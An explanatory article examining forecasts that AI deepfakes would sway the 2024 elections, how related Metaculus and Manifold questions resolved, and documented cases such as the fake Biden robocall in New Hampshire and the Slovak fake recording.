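# Forecasts of deepfakes affecting the 2024 elections and how they resolved

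## What was predicted before the 2024 elections

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. During 2023 and 2024, technology executives, officials and researchers predicted that deepfakes would flood the 2024 election campaigns, and some warned that a fake might decide who won. Other researchers thought the danger was much smaller. Users of Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting websites, estimated the probability of versions of these predictions.

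A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing down or miscaptioning real footage. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019), where they argued that successful deception had never depended on advanced technology. In one well-known case, someone slowed down a video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk. The Media Manipulation Casebook's entry on cheap fakes cites reporting by the broadcaster NPR that deepfakes were mostly absent from the 2020 presidential election because cheap fakes worked well enough.

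The 2024 elections looked different from earlier ones because of the number of voters and the arrival of cheap AI tools. Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler, in an analysis for the Munich Security Conference (2024), counted more than 60 countries holding votes, with over half the world's population. Analysts at Brookings recount that after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, much commentary foresaw a "disinformation nightmare" in 2024. The American presidential election would be the first in which anyone could produce a convincing fake in seconds.

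### The warnings

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave one of the best-known early warnings. On 26 June 2023 he told CNBC that the 2024 elections would be "a mess". He expected this because social media companies had not solved the problem of false AI content and were shrinking the teams that dealt with it, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'*. Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023) reports that he told a festival in Aspen the same day that every side would use generative AI to harm its opponents. By October he had extended the forecast to India and Europe, saying their elections would be "awash" with AI-generated fakes, the Harvard Gazette (2023) reported. Schmidt never said what would count as a mess, but he did predict a large number of fakes.

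Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2023) on 28 December 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation". He was "completely terrified", but said he could not prove the forecast and hoped to be wrong. He thought fake footage of President Biden being rushed to hospital, a run on the banks, or bombings could fool people in the last days before a vote. According to the story, researchers expected worse than in 2020 because X, Meta and YouTube had laid off staff and, by the advocacy group Free Press's count, had together dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation.

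The World Economic Forum published *The Global Risks Report 2024* on 10 January 2024, drawing on a survey of 1,490 experts conducted in September and October 2023. The experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe of 34 risks over the next two years. When asked to pick up to five risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 53% chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, behind extreme weather at 66%.

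The two-year ranking covers false information from every source, not only AI, and it measures how severe the experts thought the harm would be, not how likely. The 53% figure does concern AI, but the survey question didn't mention deepfakes or elections. The Forum's own writers made the connection to elections. Its summary, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), quotes their statement that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". They also thought it might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments and lead to unrest.

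Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, likened the threat of AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to Carr and Köhler, who cite the Financial Times of 28 February 2024. Digital Watch's *EU concerned about deepfakes in elections* reports her argument that a deepfake takes only 30 minutes to make and that extensive use could undermine the fairness of elections.

Christiaan Hetzner's Fortune article of 18 April 2024, *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, noted that Biden won the 2020 popular vote by more than seven million votes but carried Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined 44,000. Had Donald Trump won all three, the electoral college would have tied and the House of Representatives would have chosen the president. Julius van de Laar, a former Obama campaign aide, told a conference in London that a few counties in a few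 states would probably decide the 2024 race, so "AI might just make the difference". He said anyone could make fake robocalls (automated phone calls that play a recording) for free and with almost no effort.

About 22,000 Biden voters switching to Trump, in the right proportions across the three states, would have produced the tie, whether a deepfake, an ordinary advertisement or a bad debate had changed their minds. A small shift in votes could therefore be decisive, but that is no reason to expect a deepfake to cause such a shift. A deepfake that moved as many votes in a safe state would not have changed the outcome.

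### The sceptics

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that the alarm was misplaced because falsehoods were harder to distribute than to produce. They first made the case in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), after a capable Meta language model leaked, and developed it that June in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). Producing a falsehood was already easy, they argued, since anyone skilled with Photoshop could make almost anything look real. The bottleneck was getting it into people's feeds, which generative AI did not make easier.

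Their example was a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had a paid blue check on Twitter, which made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it. An old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect.

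Kapoor and Narayanan expected many more deepfakes, and thought that if these reached voters, a major cause would be the platforms' retreat from moderation. Schmidt held a similar view about moderation. Kapoor and Narayanan also noted that studies of Russian social media accounts in the 2016 US election had found no meaningful effect on attitudes or voting. The weaker part of their case is the assumption that AI doesn't change the cost of distribution. Carr and Köhler point out that AI makes networks of automated accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot, which would ease the distribution bottleneck that the argument relies on.

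Other sceptics, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits the consumption of misinformation far more than supply does. Falsehoods were already abundant and free, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small and very active minority, often strong partisans with little trust in institutions, consumed most of the total. Extra supply would compete for the same finite attention. Better-made fakes would also make little difference, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. They estimated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable news for the balance to shift towards misinformation. They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, a significant limitation in a forecast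 for 2024, when India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh all voted.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told Fortune in April 2023 that he did not expect 2024 to look significantly different from 2016 or 2020, given how much misinformation people already wrote by hand. He said video deepfakes were not yet good enough to play a big role, but he worried about cloned voices and could easily imagine a fake recording surfacing at a key moment in an election.

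Alexandra Lindsay and Greg Dale, two technologists who had worked on digital strategy for hundreds of American campaigns, shared that worry. In early January 2024 The Information, a technology news site, published their *5 Predictions About How AI Will (and Won't) Affect the 2024 U.S. Election*:

1. AI-generated audio would cause far more disruption than photos and videos, and at least one high-profile audio deepfake would have an impact on a local race. Fake audio was easier to make than fake video, and phone carriers could not block illegal political robocalls in real time.
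2. Nobody would carry out large-scale, personalised persuasion with AI. Few voters are persuadable, detailed data on them is hard to get, and platforms and phone carriers restrict mass messaging.
3. Congress and the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, would pass the first federal rules restricting or labelling AI-generated political advertisements before the vote, and such advertisements would not be a major factor.
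4. Campaigning in five or more languages would become normal, as most campaigns took up AI translation.
5. TikTok's recommendation algorithm would become the "Cambridge Analytica" of 2024, after the consultancy at the centre of an earlier scandal over political data. Whichever party lost the presidency would blame the algorithm, and for years no one would be able to prove or disprove the charge.

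Most of these forecasts are far easier to check than predictions of "a mess" or "a tsunami". For example, anyone can check whether federal rules existed by election day. The forecast about a local race is harder to check, because an observer would have to show that the audio made a difference, and Lindsay and Dale themselves expected many incidents to go unnoticed.

More sceptics spoke up as the year went on. In July 2024 Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that it had so far "proved remarkably hard to fool huge swathes of voters with deepfakes" (quoted in The Daily Beast). In September, two months before the American vote, *AI's impact on elections is being overblown* (Simon, McBride and Altay, 2024) criticised the flow of doom-laden predictions. Many countries had already voted by then, so these later judgements carry less weight as forecasts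 than those of 2023. The Brookings analysts thought AI had changed less than people first feared, but that a last-minute fake could still deter voters and that a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

### Four meanings of "affect the election"

Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press in December 2023 that high-tech fakes had already affected elections around the world. In Slovakia, for example, fake audio of a liberal candidate circulated days before the vote, and people shared it as real. This is evidence that the fake spread and that some people probably believed it, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

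The phrase "affect the election" can mean that a fake appears, that it spreads widely, that people believe it, or that it changes the result. Each of these is harder to prove than the one before. A single file proves that a fake exists, and view counts can show how far it spread. Measuring belief requires a survey or an experiment. Showing that a fake changed the result requires estimating whether and how people would have voted without it.

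The table sorts the main predictions by these meanings. "Will" means the forecaster predicted the effect outright, "could" means they said it was possible, and "doubted" means they thought it unlikely or small. A dash means they made no clear claim.

| Forecaster | A fake appears | It spreads widely | People believe it | It changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | will | will | — | — |
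| Etzioni | will | could | could | — |
| World Economic Forum | will | could | — | — |
| Jourová | could | could | — | — |
| Van de Laar | could | — | could | could |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | will | could | — | doubted |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier | could | doubted | doubted | doubted |
| Lindsay and Dale | will | — | — | will, in a local race |

Nobody in either camp denied that deepfakes would appear, so their appearance could not settle the argument. The camps disagreed about how widely deepfakes would spread and what effects they would have. On these points the alarmed forecasters mostly said "could" or "might", so almost no outcome could prove them wrong. Only Lindsay and Dale, who thought the general alarm excessive, predicted without qualification that deepfakes would affect a race. Jourová and the Forum fit the table least well because they feared for the fairness of elections and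 the legitimacy of governments, which deepfakes can damage without changing who wins.

### How Metaculus and Manifold work

A forecasting question about whether deepfakes will affect an election has to define "affect" so that someone can later decide the answer. On Metaculus, every question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding between Yes and No. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, each forecaster enters a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The site combines these into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is known, an administrator applies the criteria and the site scores each forecaster on the probabilities they gave. Administrators can also resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or annul it if its wording is flawed. In either case, nobody receives a score.

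Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. Users buy Yes or No shares, and a Yes share pays one unit if the answer turns out to be Yes and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks an event has a 60% chance therefore expects to gain by buying Yes at any price below 0.60, and each purchase pushes the price up. The current price serves as the crowd's probability. Any user can write a question, and its author usually decides how it resolves, so the result of a market on whether deepfakes "affected" an election may depend on how one person interprets the word.

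## The forecasting questions and how they resolved

Metaculus users answered three forecasting questions about AI and the 2024 elections, and all three resolved No. On one, the community still gave Yes a 66% chance eight weeks after the US election.

Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) was the question closest to the warnings of 2023. It opened on 23 May 2023 and covered every G20 country. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) opened less than three weeks later. Meta uses that term for networks of fake accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. The third question, Metaculus' *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country* (2023), was about election infrastructure, not deepfakes.

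Two older Metaculus questions offer a comparison. *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* dates from the 2018 campaign, and *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) covered all deepfakes, political or not.

| Question, in short | Open for forecasts | Forecasters | Last forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a politician in a G20 country claim, before 2025, that a deepfake cost them a major election? | 23 May 2023 to 31 Dec 2024 | 187 | 1% | No |
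| Will Meta claim that AI-driven coordinated inauthentic behaviour tried to influence the 2024 US presidential election? | 11 June 2023 to 31 Dec 2024 | 65 | 66% | No |
| Will people widely attribute a major attack on a G20 country's voting systems to an AI before 2025? | 23 May 2023 to 31 Dec 2024 | 75 | 0.1% | No |
| Will a deepfake video of a candidate for national office in the US in 2018 get at least 2 million views? | 2018 | 81 | 20% | No |
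| Will a successful deepfake that causes real damage make a major news source's front page in 2023? | 22 Dec 2022 to 31 Dec 2023 | 211 | 75% | Yes |

### What a Yes required

For the G20 question, a politician only had to claim that a deepfake had cost them the election, and nobody had to show that the claim was true. Losing candidates often look for something to blame, and India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Britain and the United States all voted in 2024, so many would have the chance. In Turkey, also a G20 member, a presidential candidate had quit the race less than two weeks before the question opened, complaining of a deepfake sex tape. A high forecast was reasonable in May 2023 even for someone who thought deepfakes would change no votes.

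The question could also have missed a real effect, because a candidate who lost because of a deepfake might never find out or prefer not to say so. Slovakia is not a G20 country, so a complaint about the fake audio in its 2023 election would not have counted.

Mark Robinson, the Republican nominee for governor of North Carolina, came fairly close to meeting the question's terms when he said that damaging material about him was the work of AI. PolitiFact (2024) cites an expert who told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible". Robinson lost, but he made the claim during the campaign to defend himself, not afterwards to explain his defeat. The material also consisted of written comments, and the question covered only "image, video, or audio".

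A surprise was much less likely on the voting-systems question, because a Yes required an unprecedented event and wide agreement about its cause within 19 months. A user copied the question to Manifold, where nine people traded on it and it also resolved No. According to the background text on Manifold's *Will a major attack on voting systems in a G20 country*, Russian hackers targeted election systems in all 50 American states in 2016 and got deep into Illinois's voter database, but didn't change any votes. According to the same text, nobody had been able to trace a major attack on voting systems to an AI as of May 2023.

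Of the five questions, only the one from 2018 set a numerical threshold for how widely a deepfake had to spread. The 2023 question required "real damage" and front-page coverage, and it resolved Yes in March 2024. Non-political deepfakes, such as a fraud or a celebrity hoax, could also have met those criteria, so the Yes is weak evidence about elections. None of the five asked whether a deepfake had changed anyone's vote.

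### What the scores add to the last forecasts

A forecast of 1% on the last day of a question tells a reader little about what the community believed a year earlier. Metaculus does not only record the last forecast, however. It also gives the community prediction a baseline score, which compares it with a constant forecast of 50% over the question's whole life. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score of a Yes-or-No question at any moment is

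100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, because log₂ 0.5 is −1. Certainty in the right answer would score 100. Confident mistakes cost far more than confident successes earn: a forecast of 99% Yes scores +99 if the answer is Yes and −564 if it is No. Metaculus averages these scores over the time between the question's opening and its scheduled close.

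The G20 question scored −51.7. To find the constant forecast that would have earned the same score, set 100 × (1 + log₂ p) equal to −51.7. Then log₂ p is −1.517, and p is 0.35. The question resolved No, so p is the probability of No, and the score matches that of a forecaster who said 65% Yes on the first day and never moved. Someone who said 1% throughout would have scored almost +99. The same sum for the other questions gives these results:

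| Question | Baseline score | Equivalent constant forecast of Yes | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician blames a deepfake (G20) | −51.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Meta claims AI-driven behaviour | −83.7 | 72% | 66% |
| AI attack on voting systems | +89.6 | 7% | 0.1% |
| Deepfake of a 2018 candidate | +63.2 | 23% | 20% |
| Damaging deepfake in 2023 | +30.8 | 62% | 75% |

The community's forecast on the G20 question stayed well above 1% for a long time and fell as the elections passed without the claim, while its forecast on the Meta question hardly fell.

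The equivalent forecast is a summary and does not show what forecasters thought in any given month. If the community stood at 1% for the last quarter of the G20 question's life, its forecasts over the first three quarters must have been equivalent to a constant 75%. A forecast of 99% for about four and a half months and 1% for the rest would also produce −51.7, though it is hard to see what could have made forecasters so sure. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to the times when forecasters were most wrong, so on a question that resolved No, the average forecast can't have been higher than the equivalent one. For the G20 question, the average was at most 65%.

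Five questions also cannot show whether the forecasters were well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 65% should see a No about one time in three. Metaculus warns that the score on a single question is not very informative. The two bad scores above would be misleading on their own, since all five average about +10, close to the +13 that Metaculus reported for all its resolved Yes-or-No questions in November 2023.

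### Why the Meta question resolved No

Meta's quarterly threat reports, which describe the networks the company has removed, contained a lot about AI in 2024. This may explain why forecasters stayed so confident. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus was 73% and the mean was 64%, based on 61 forecasters.

*Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, 2024), published on 15 August 2024, listed several uses of generative AI by Russian operations. One network ran websites for made-up news outlets, including Euro Top News, which pretended to be British. Its operators probably used AI to summarise real articles from outlets such as Fox News and the Telegraph, so that the copies would look original. They also invented journalists, many with AI-generated profile photos, and posted YouTube videos in which AI-generated newsreaders attacked President Biden and the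 Democrats for sending aid to Ukraine instead of spending the money at home. Meta removed 20 Facebook accounts, 14 pages and nine Instagram accounts from this small network, and only about 300 accounts followed any of the pages.

The same report covers Doppelganger, a much more persistent Russian operation that imitates the websites of real news organisations. The operation used AI-generated images, probably to avoid automated detection, and appeared to rely on AI tools to write and translate posts.

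A forecaster could argue for Yes on the grounds that Meta had found coordinated inauthentic behaviour and described its use of AI, and that some of the content attacked the president's party in an election year. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) adds that Doppelganger's operators did not pause targeting the United States on Meta's apps until mid-November, after the election.

But Meta never put these pieces together to make the claim that the question was about. It described the newsreader videos as part of a campaign about Western support for Ukraine, and Biden had left the race by the time the August report came out. When discussing the American election, Franklin and colleagues mostly predicted what Russian operations would do next. They also judged that AI had brought the operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains", which is hard to read as a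 description of an AI-driven campaign.

Meta's third-quarter report, published in December, did not clearly support a Yes resolution. According to *Old Meets New in Online Influence* (Goldstein, 2024), it detailed five networks, two run from India and the others from Moldova, Iran and Lebanon. Meta also said that month that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers had rated.

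The fourth-quarter report came out in February 2025, before the question's scheduled resolution on 31 March, and describes the case that came closest to a Yes. A network of fake accounts run from Benin used profile photos that were probably AI-generated and posted what looked like AI images. It mostly targeted France, but one of its pages ran a few advertisements for a website that imitated Kamala Harris's campaign site and misrepresented her positions. The page had one follower when Meta removed it. Meta did not say that AI had made the false website or driven the operation.

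The same report has a better example from another country. A network in Ghana promoted an invented youth movement and praised Mahamudu Bawumia, who lost the presidential election in December 2024. Some of its fake accounts had AI-generated faces. OpenAI, which alerted Meta to the network, found that the operators had used generative AI to write the comments that made the movement look popular. A No would have been much harder to defend if the network had supported an American candidate.

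The outcome was therefore most likely due to the phrase "AI-driven" and the requirement that Meta itself make the claim. On a literal reading, No was the better answer. The forecasters' 66% at the end of December is hard to explain as a prediction about events, since the election was over and only one quarterly report was still to come. They were largely guessing how Metaculus would read the question. Meta's vocabulary has since changed, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has a section headed "AI-Enabled Influence Operations".

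### A similar question from RAND

RAND, an American research organisation, had posed a question about the same Meta reports on its forecasting site a year earlier. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports* (2023) opened in June 2023 and asked whether the reports would indicate that a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "may have been used" in an influence operation. Using a model to generate content or help create fake accounts would count. Meta did not have to say that AI drove the operation, that the operation targeted an election, or even that AI was certainly used.

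Meta's report for the second quarter of 2023 described an operation in Turkey whose fake accounts had AI-generated profile photos. In October RAND clarified that images did not count and that a Yes resolution required the use of a model that produces text. The following month Meta said it had seen no evidence of covert influence operations using generative AI, NBC Boston reported. The question closed on 1 January 2024, when the crowd of 135 forecasters gave Yes a 16% chance, and resolved No.

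Those forecasters did well, though the clarification removed the easiest way for the question to resolve Yes. The timing also mattered, because Meta's August 2024 report, which described probable AI summaries and AI-written posts, would almost certainly have led to a Yes under RAND's rules. The Metaculus question covered that same report and resolved No.

A user proposed *Based on Meta's 2024 threat disruption reports, from where will the majority* (2024) to the RAND Forecasting Initiative as a follow-up question. The user assumed that AI influence operations would target the presidential election and asked only whether most would come from Russia, another foreign country or the United States. Under the draft rules, the question would have resolved on a statement by Meta about where most influence campaigns came from, whether or not they used AI, and would have been voided if Meta drew no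 conclusion.

### The Manifold markets

Manifold's traders dealt with questions closer to the public worry. Manifold's *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* concerned the 2024 presidential campaign. A scandal had to involve a deepfake that met three conditions:

1. Its creator apparently meant to influence the election.
2. It reached at least 100,000 voters.
3. Someone conclusively debunked it, yet many people still believed it, according to mainstream news media.

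A commenter noted that the fake Biden robocall before the New Hampshire primary had reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most, a quarter of the number required. The third condition is odder because it would have excluded a deepfake that nobody ever exposed, however many votes it changed, as well as one that people stopped believing once journalists had debunked it. The market price was 26% in September 2024, with 41 traders.

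It is unclear whether this market resolved Yes or No. Manifold's *Markets by Zen Spam*, an aggregator's listing of the market author's questions, marks it as resolved and shows 51%, but that figure is a price, not the outcome. The same listing shows 55% for a resolved market on whether Trump would win any state that Hillary Clinton carried in 2016, even though the answer was Yes because he won Nevada. At most, the 51% suggests that traders were split over whether anything in the campaign had met the three conditions.

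Manifold's *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt* had a stricter definition of "used". Someone had to fake a recording of a politician saying something inflammatory, and the opposing party, or a news organisation aligned with it, had to present the recording as evidence of wrongdoing. Its creator explained in the comments that a fake made by an ordinary person would count only if a party picked it up.

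After the election, traders asked the market's creator to resolve it, then turned to the site's moderators. A user who answered thought no such case had occurred, proposed resolving the market No by default, and asked for counterexamples. The traders considered the Biden robocall, which used a cloned voice against a candidate, but decided that it did not fabricate dirt, and the market resolved No. The market had 17 traders and an absent creator, so the outcome depended on whether anyone still paying attention could remember a qualifying case.

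Manifold's *Will there be evidence by the end of 2024 of AI having* came closest to asking whether AI had changed a result. It covered any political election anywhere in 2024 and any kind of AI, not just deepfakes. A credible report had to document an effect large enough to have altered the outcome, and election authorities or recognised independent observers had to confirm it, all by 31 December 2024.

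One trader objected that election authorities make sure officials count votes correctly and don't generally comment on what persuaded people to vote as they did. The author replied that Scandinavian countries study this extensively and pointed to a Swedish university's election research. The trader looked at it and accepted that such researchers might count as independent observers. A harder objection to answer was that credible studies can take months or a year, so evidence about an election in the second half of 2024 would probably arrive too late. The author seems to have partly intended this, since he wrote that he had no doubt AI would influence election results and wondered how long the evidence would take.

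In mid-December the price was still 21%. For a Yes, a report, an official confirmation and a finding that AI had altered a result would all have had to appear in the roughly two weeks left, so 21% looks much too high. But only nine people had traded, for a total of 267 units of play money, and correcting the price would have earned them very little. It is unclear how the author settled the market. A No could have meant either that AI changed no election or that it changed several and nobody had proved it by December 31.

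A market with looser rules had a far higher price. Manifold's *Will AI have a significant impact on a national (general) election* covers elections in OECD countries until the start of 2028, and stood at 82% in December 2025. The longer deadline accounts for part of the difference, but so do the rules. The market can resolve Yes if AI changes the outcome of an election, noticeably changes voters' behaviour (with swings of around 5 to 10% as a guide), increases political polarisation, or leads to substantial policy changes or election reforms. A trader could therefore buy Yes at 82% while expecting that no deepfake would ever decide an election. The market's creator will judge the evidence and holds a small position in it.

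## The deepfakes that appeared, and what they did

The best-documented deepfake of the 2024 elections was an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice, which thousands of New Hampshire voters received on Sunday 21 January, two days before the state's presidential primary. Investigators have established who ordered it, who made it and how many calls went out. The evidence is much thinner for the foreign cases that people cite as proof that deepfakes sway elections, and in two of them it is doubtful that a deepfake played any part.

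### The Biden robocall

The cloned voice said that Republicans were pushing Democrats and independents to take part in the primary, and added one of Biden's pet phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". It then told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", because voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. In fact, voting in the primary did not stop anyone from voting in November.

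The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, found in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and ordered the calls. He had recently worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign had paid Kramer $259,946 in December and January, mostly to get Phillips onto the ballot in other states. The campaign denied any knowledge of the call, and Kramer also said it had not known.

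Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, made the recording with voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs. In NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), he said the work took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. Kramer's father sent him $150 for it. Carpenter said he had thought the campaigns approved of the imitations.

Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Reports often turn this estimate of calls into an audience of up to 25,000 people. The FCC later obtained the phone company's records and counted 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 in the evening. Some of those presumably rang out or went to voicemail that nobody played.

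Kramer also faked the caller ID so that the calls appeared to come from a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Confused voters began calling the number within minutes. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden and asked to come off the list, so she seems to have believed it was him. The former chair alerted the state's lawyers on Monday morning, and news coverage began the same day, which left a full day for corrections before the vote.

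Kramer has said he wanted to warn the country about AI, and called the stunt "my one good deed this year". Some of the evidence fits this. He told investigators that he picked the former chair's number partly because of that person's media contacts, which suggests he wanted the call to get attention. But he also told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call and asked him to delete their emails, and he admitted his role only after Carpenter had gone public.

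The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. The violation was the false caller ID, so the FCC could have imposed the same fine for calls that used a human impersonator. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million.

In the criminal case, New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer had admitted arranging the calls. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll outside the voter suppression law because the national party had not sanctioned it, according to *New Hampshire jury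 acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). They also said that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate. The acquittal is poor evidence that the call was harmless, because the defence was largely about what the law covered.

The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call then brought a civil case. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that all three realised the voice was not Biden's and voted, though people who sue over a fake call are hardly typical of those who received it. Kramer never appeared in court, and in November 2025 a judge ordered him to pay each of the three voters $7,500 and banned him from doing anything similar nationwide. He said he would not pay the voters or the FCC's fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political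 Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls*.

The call did not change who won. *On the trail* (Steinhauser, 2024) reported an early count of 77,051 write-in votes for Biden and 23,977 votes for Phillips. Biden's lead of about 53,000 was more than five times the number of calls, and the primary awarded no delegates.

The robocall reached thousands of phones and probably fooled some people, but its effect on turnout is harder to judge. The day before the calls, *Scanlan lays out primary predictions* (Tracy, 2024) reported the New Hampshire secretary of state's forecast that 88,000 people would vote in the Democratic primary. About 121,000 did. The Center for Politics (2024) thought the split between Democratic and Republican voters was roughly what one would expect when a president faces no serious challenger. This doesn't prove that nobody stayed at home, because a forecast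 that far off could have hidden a small drop. But if every call had kept one voter away, turnout would have fallen by about 7%.

### Slovakia's fake recording

Many of the warnings about 2024 drew on Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that a recording began to circulate on social networks and in chain emails two days before the vote, and that tens of thousands of people heard it. In the recording, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the well-known journalist Monika Tódová appear to discuss rigging the election.

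The International Press Institute describes the fake as poor, unnatural sound played over a still picture, with subtitles to make the words clear. Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that the conversation had taken place, and fact-checkers agreed. Štefan Harabin, a former president of the Supreme Court, helped spread the fake by posting it to his more than 10,000 followers on Telegram.

Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico, won with about 23% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18%. Within two months, The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said the fake had "swung" the election. The claim is tempting because of the timing and because the result surprised people who had expected a close race or a liberal win.

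Smer's surprise win is weaker evidence that the recording changed the result than it seems, because two exit polls on election night also put Progressive Slovakia first. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so they should have captured any votes the recording had changed. They were wrong for some other reason, perhaps because Smer's voters were less willing to answer, and the same problem could have made the earlier polls overstate Šimečka's support.

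Smer also finished almost 148,000 votes ahead. For the recording to have decided who came first, it would have had to make about 74,000 Progressive Slovakia voters switch to Smer, or a larger number stay home. An effect that large seems unlikely from a clip with an audience in the tens of thousands, although nobody knows how many more people received it in private messages. A smaller shift could have affected the government that followed, since Fico's three-party coalition held 79 of the 150 seats, only three more than it needed.

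De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reject the simple story that a deepfake swung the election. They point to conditions, including low trust, that had made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation before the recording existed, and to the politicians who amplified it. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the fake played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters for Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative because data is lacking. The fake spread, and some people very likely believed it given how receptive the audience was, but nobody has shown that it changed the result.

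### Turkey's missing candidate

Muharrem İnce, a minor candidate for president of Turkey, withdrew on 11 May 2023, three days before the vote. A supposed sex tape of him had been circulating online. İnce said it was a deepfake, made by putting his face on footage from an Israeli pornographic website.

His own statement is the main basis for calling the tape a deepfake. No independent analysis has publicly confirmed that AI produced it, and it could have been an ordinary forgery. He was also under other pressure, as members of his party had been resigning and opposition supporters wanted him out of the race because they feared he would split the vote against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

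If the tape was a deepfake, it may have affected the election by driving out a candidate without persuading any voters, an effect that none of the four meanings quite covers. Even so, it is very unlikely to have changed who won. İnce's name stayed on the printed ballots and drew 0.4% of the vote. Erdoğan took 49.5% and the main opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, 44.9%, so the two went to a runoff, which Erdoğan won by more than four points. If İnce had stayed in, he would almost certainly have finished far behind both men, and they would still have met in a runoff.

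A cheap fake from the same campaign is more likely to have reached voters. At a huge rally in Istanbul that May, President Erdoğan himself showed a video that spliced Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign footage with film of a commander of the PKK, the Kurdish militant group, as if the two were allies. Making it required only ordinary video editing.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania's presidential election is the hardest to reconcile with the view that online manipulation made little difference in 2024, because a court threw out the result. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, after second-round voting had already begun abroad.

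The judges gave two main reasons. The first was that Georgescu's campaign had benefited from undeclared money, although he reported spending nothing. The second was that digital technologies and artificial intelligence had been used without transparency and in breach of electoral law. The judges also objected that his promoters had exploited social media algorithms to give him an unfair advantage. They did not identify any deepfake or make clear what they meant by artificial intelligence.

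The intelligence documents that the president had declassified two days earlier describe a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, and payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu without labelling their videos as political advertising. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also concentrated on coordinated posting and the use of influencers in its February 2025 analysis, and the promotion came mostly from real people talking about a real candidate.

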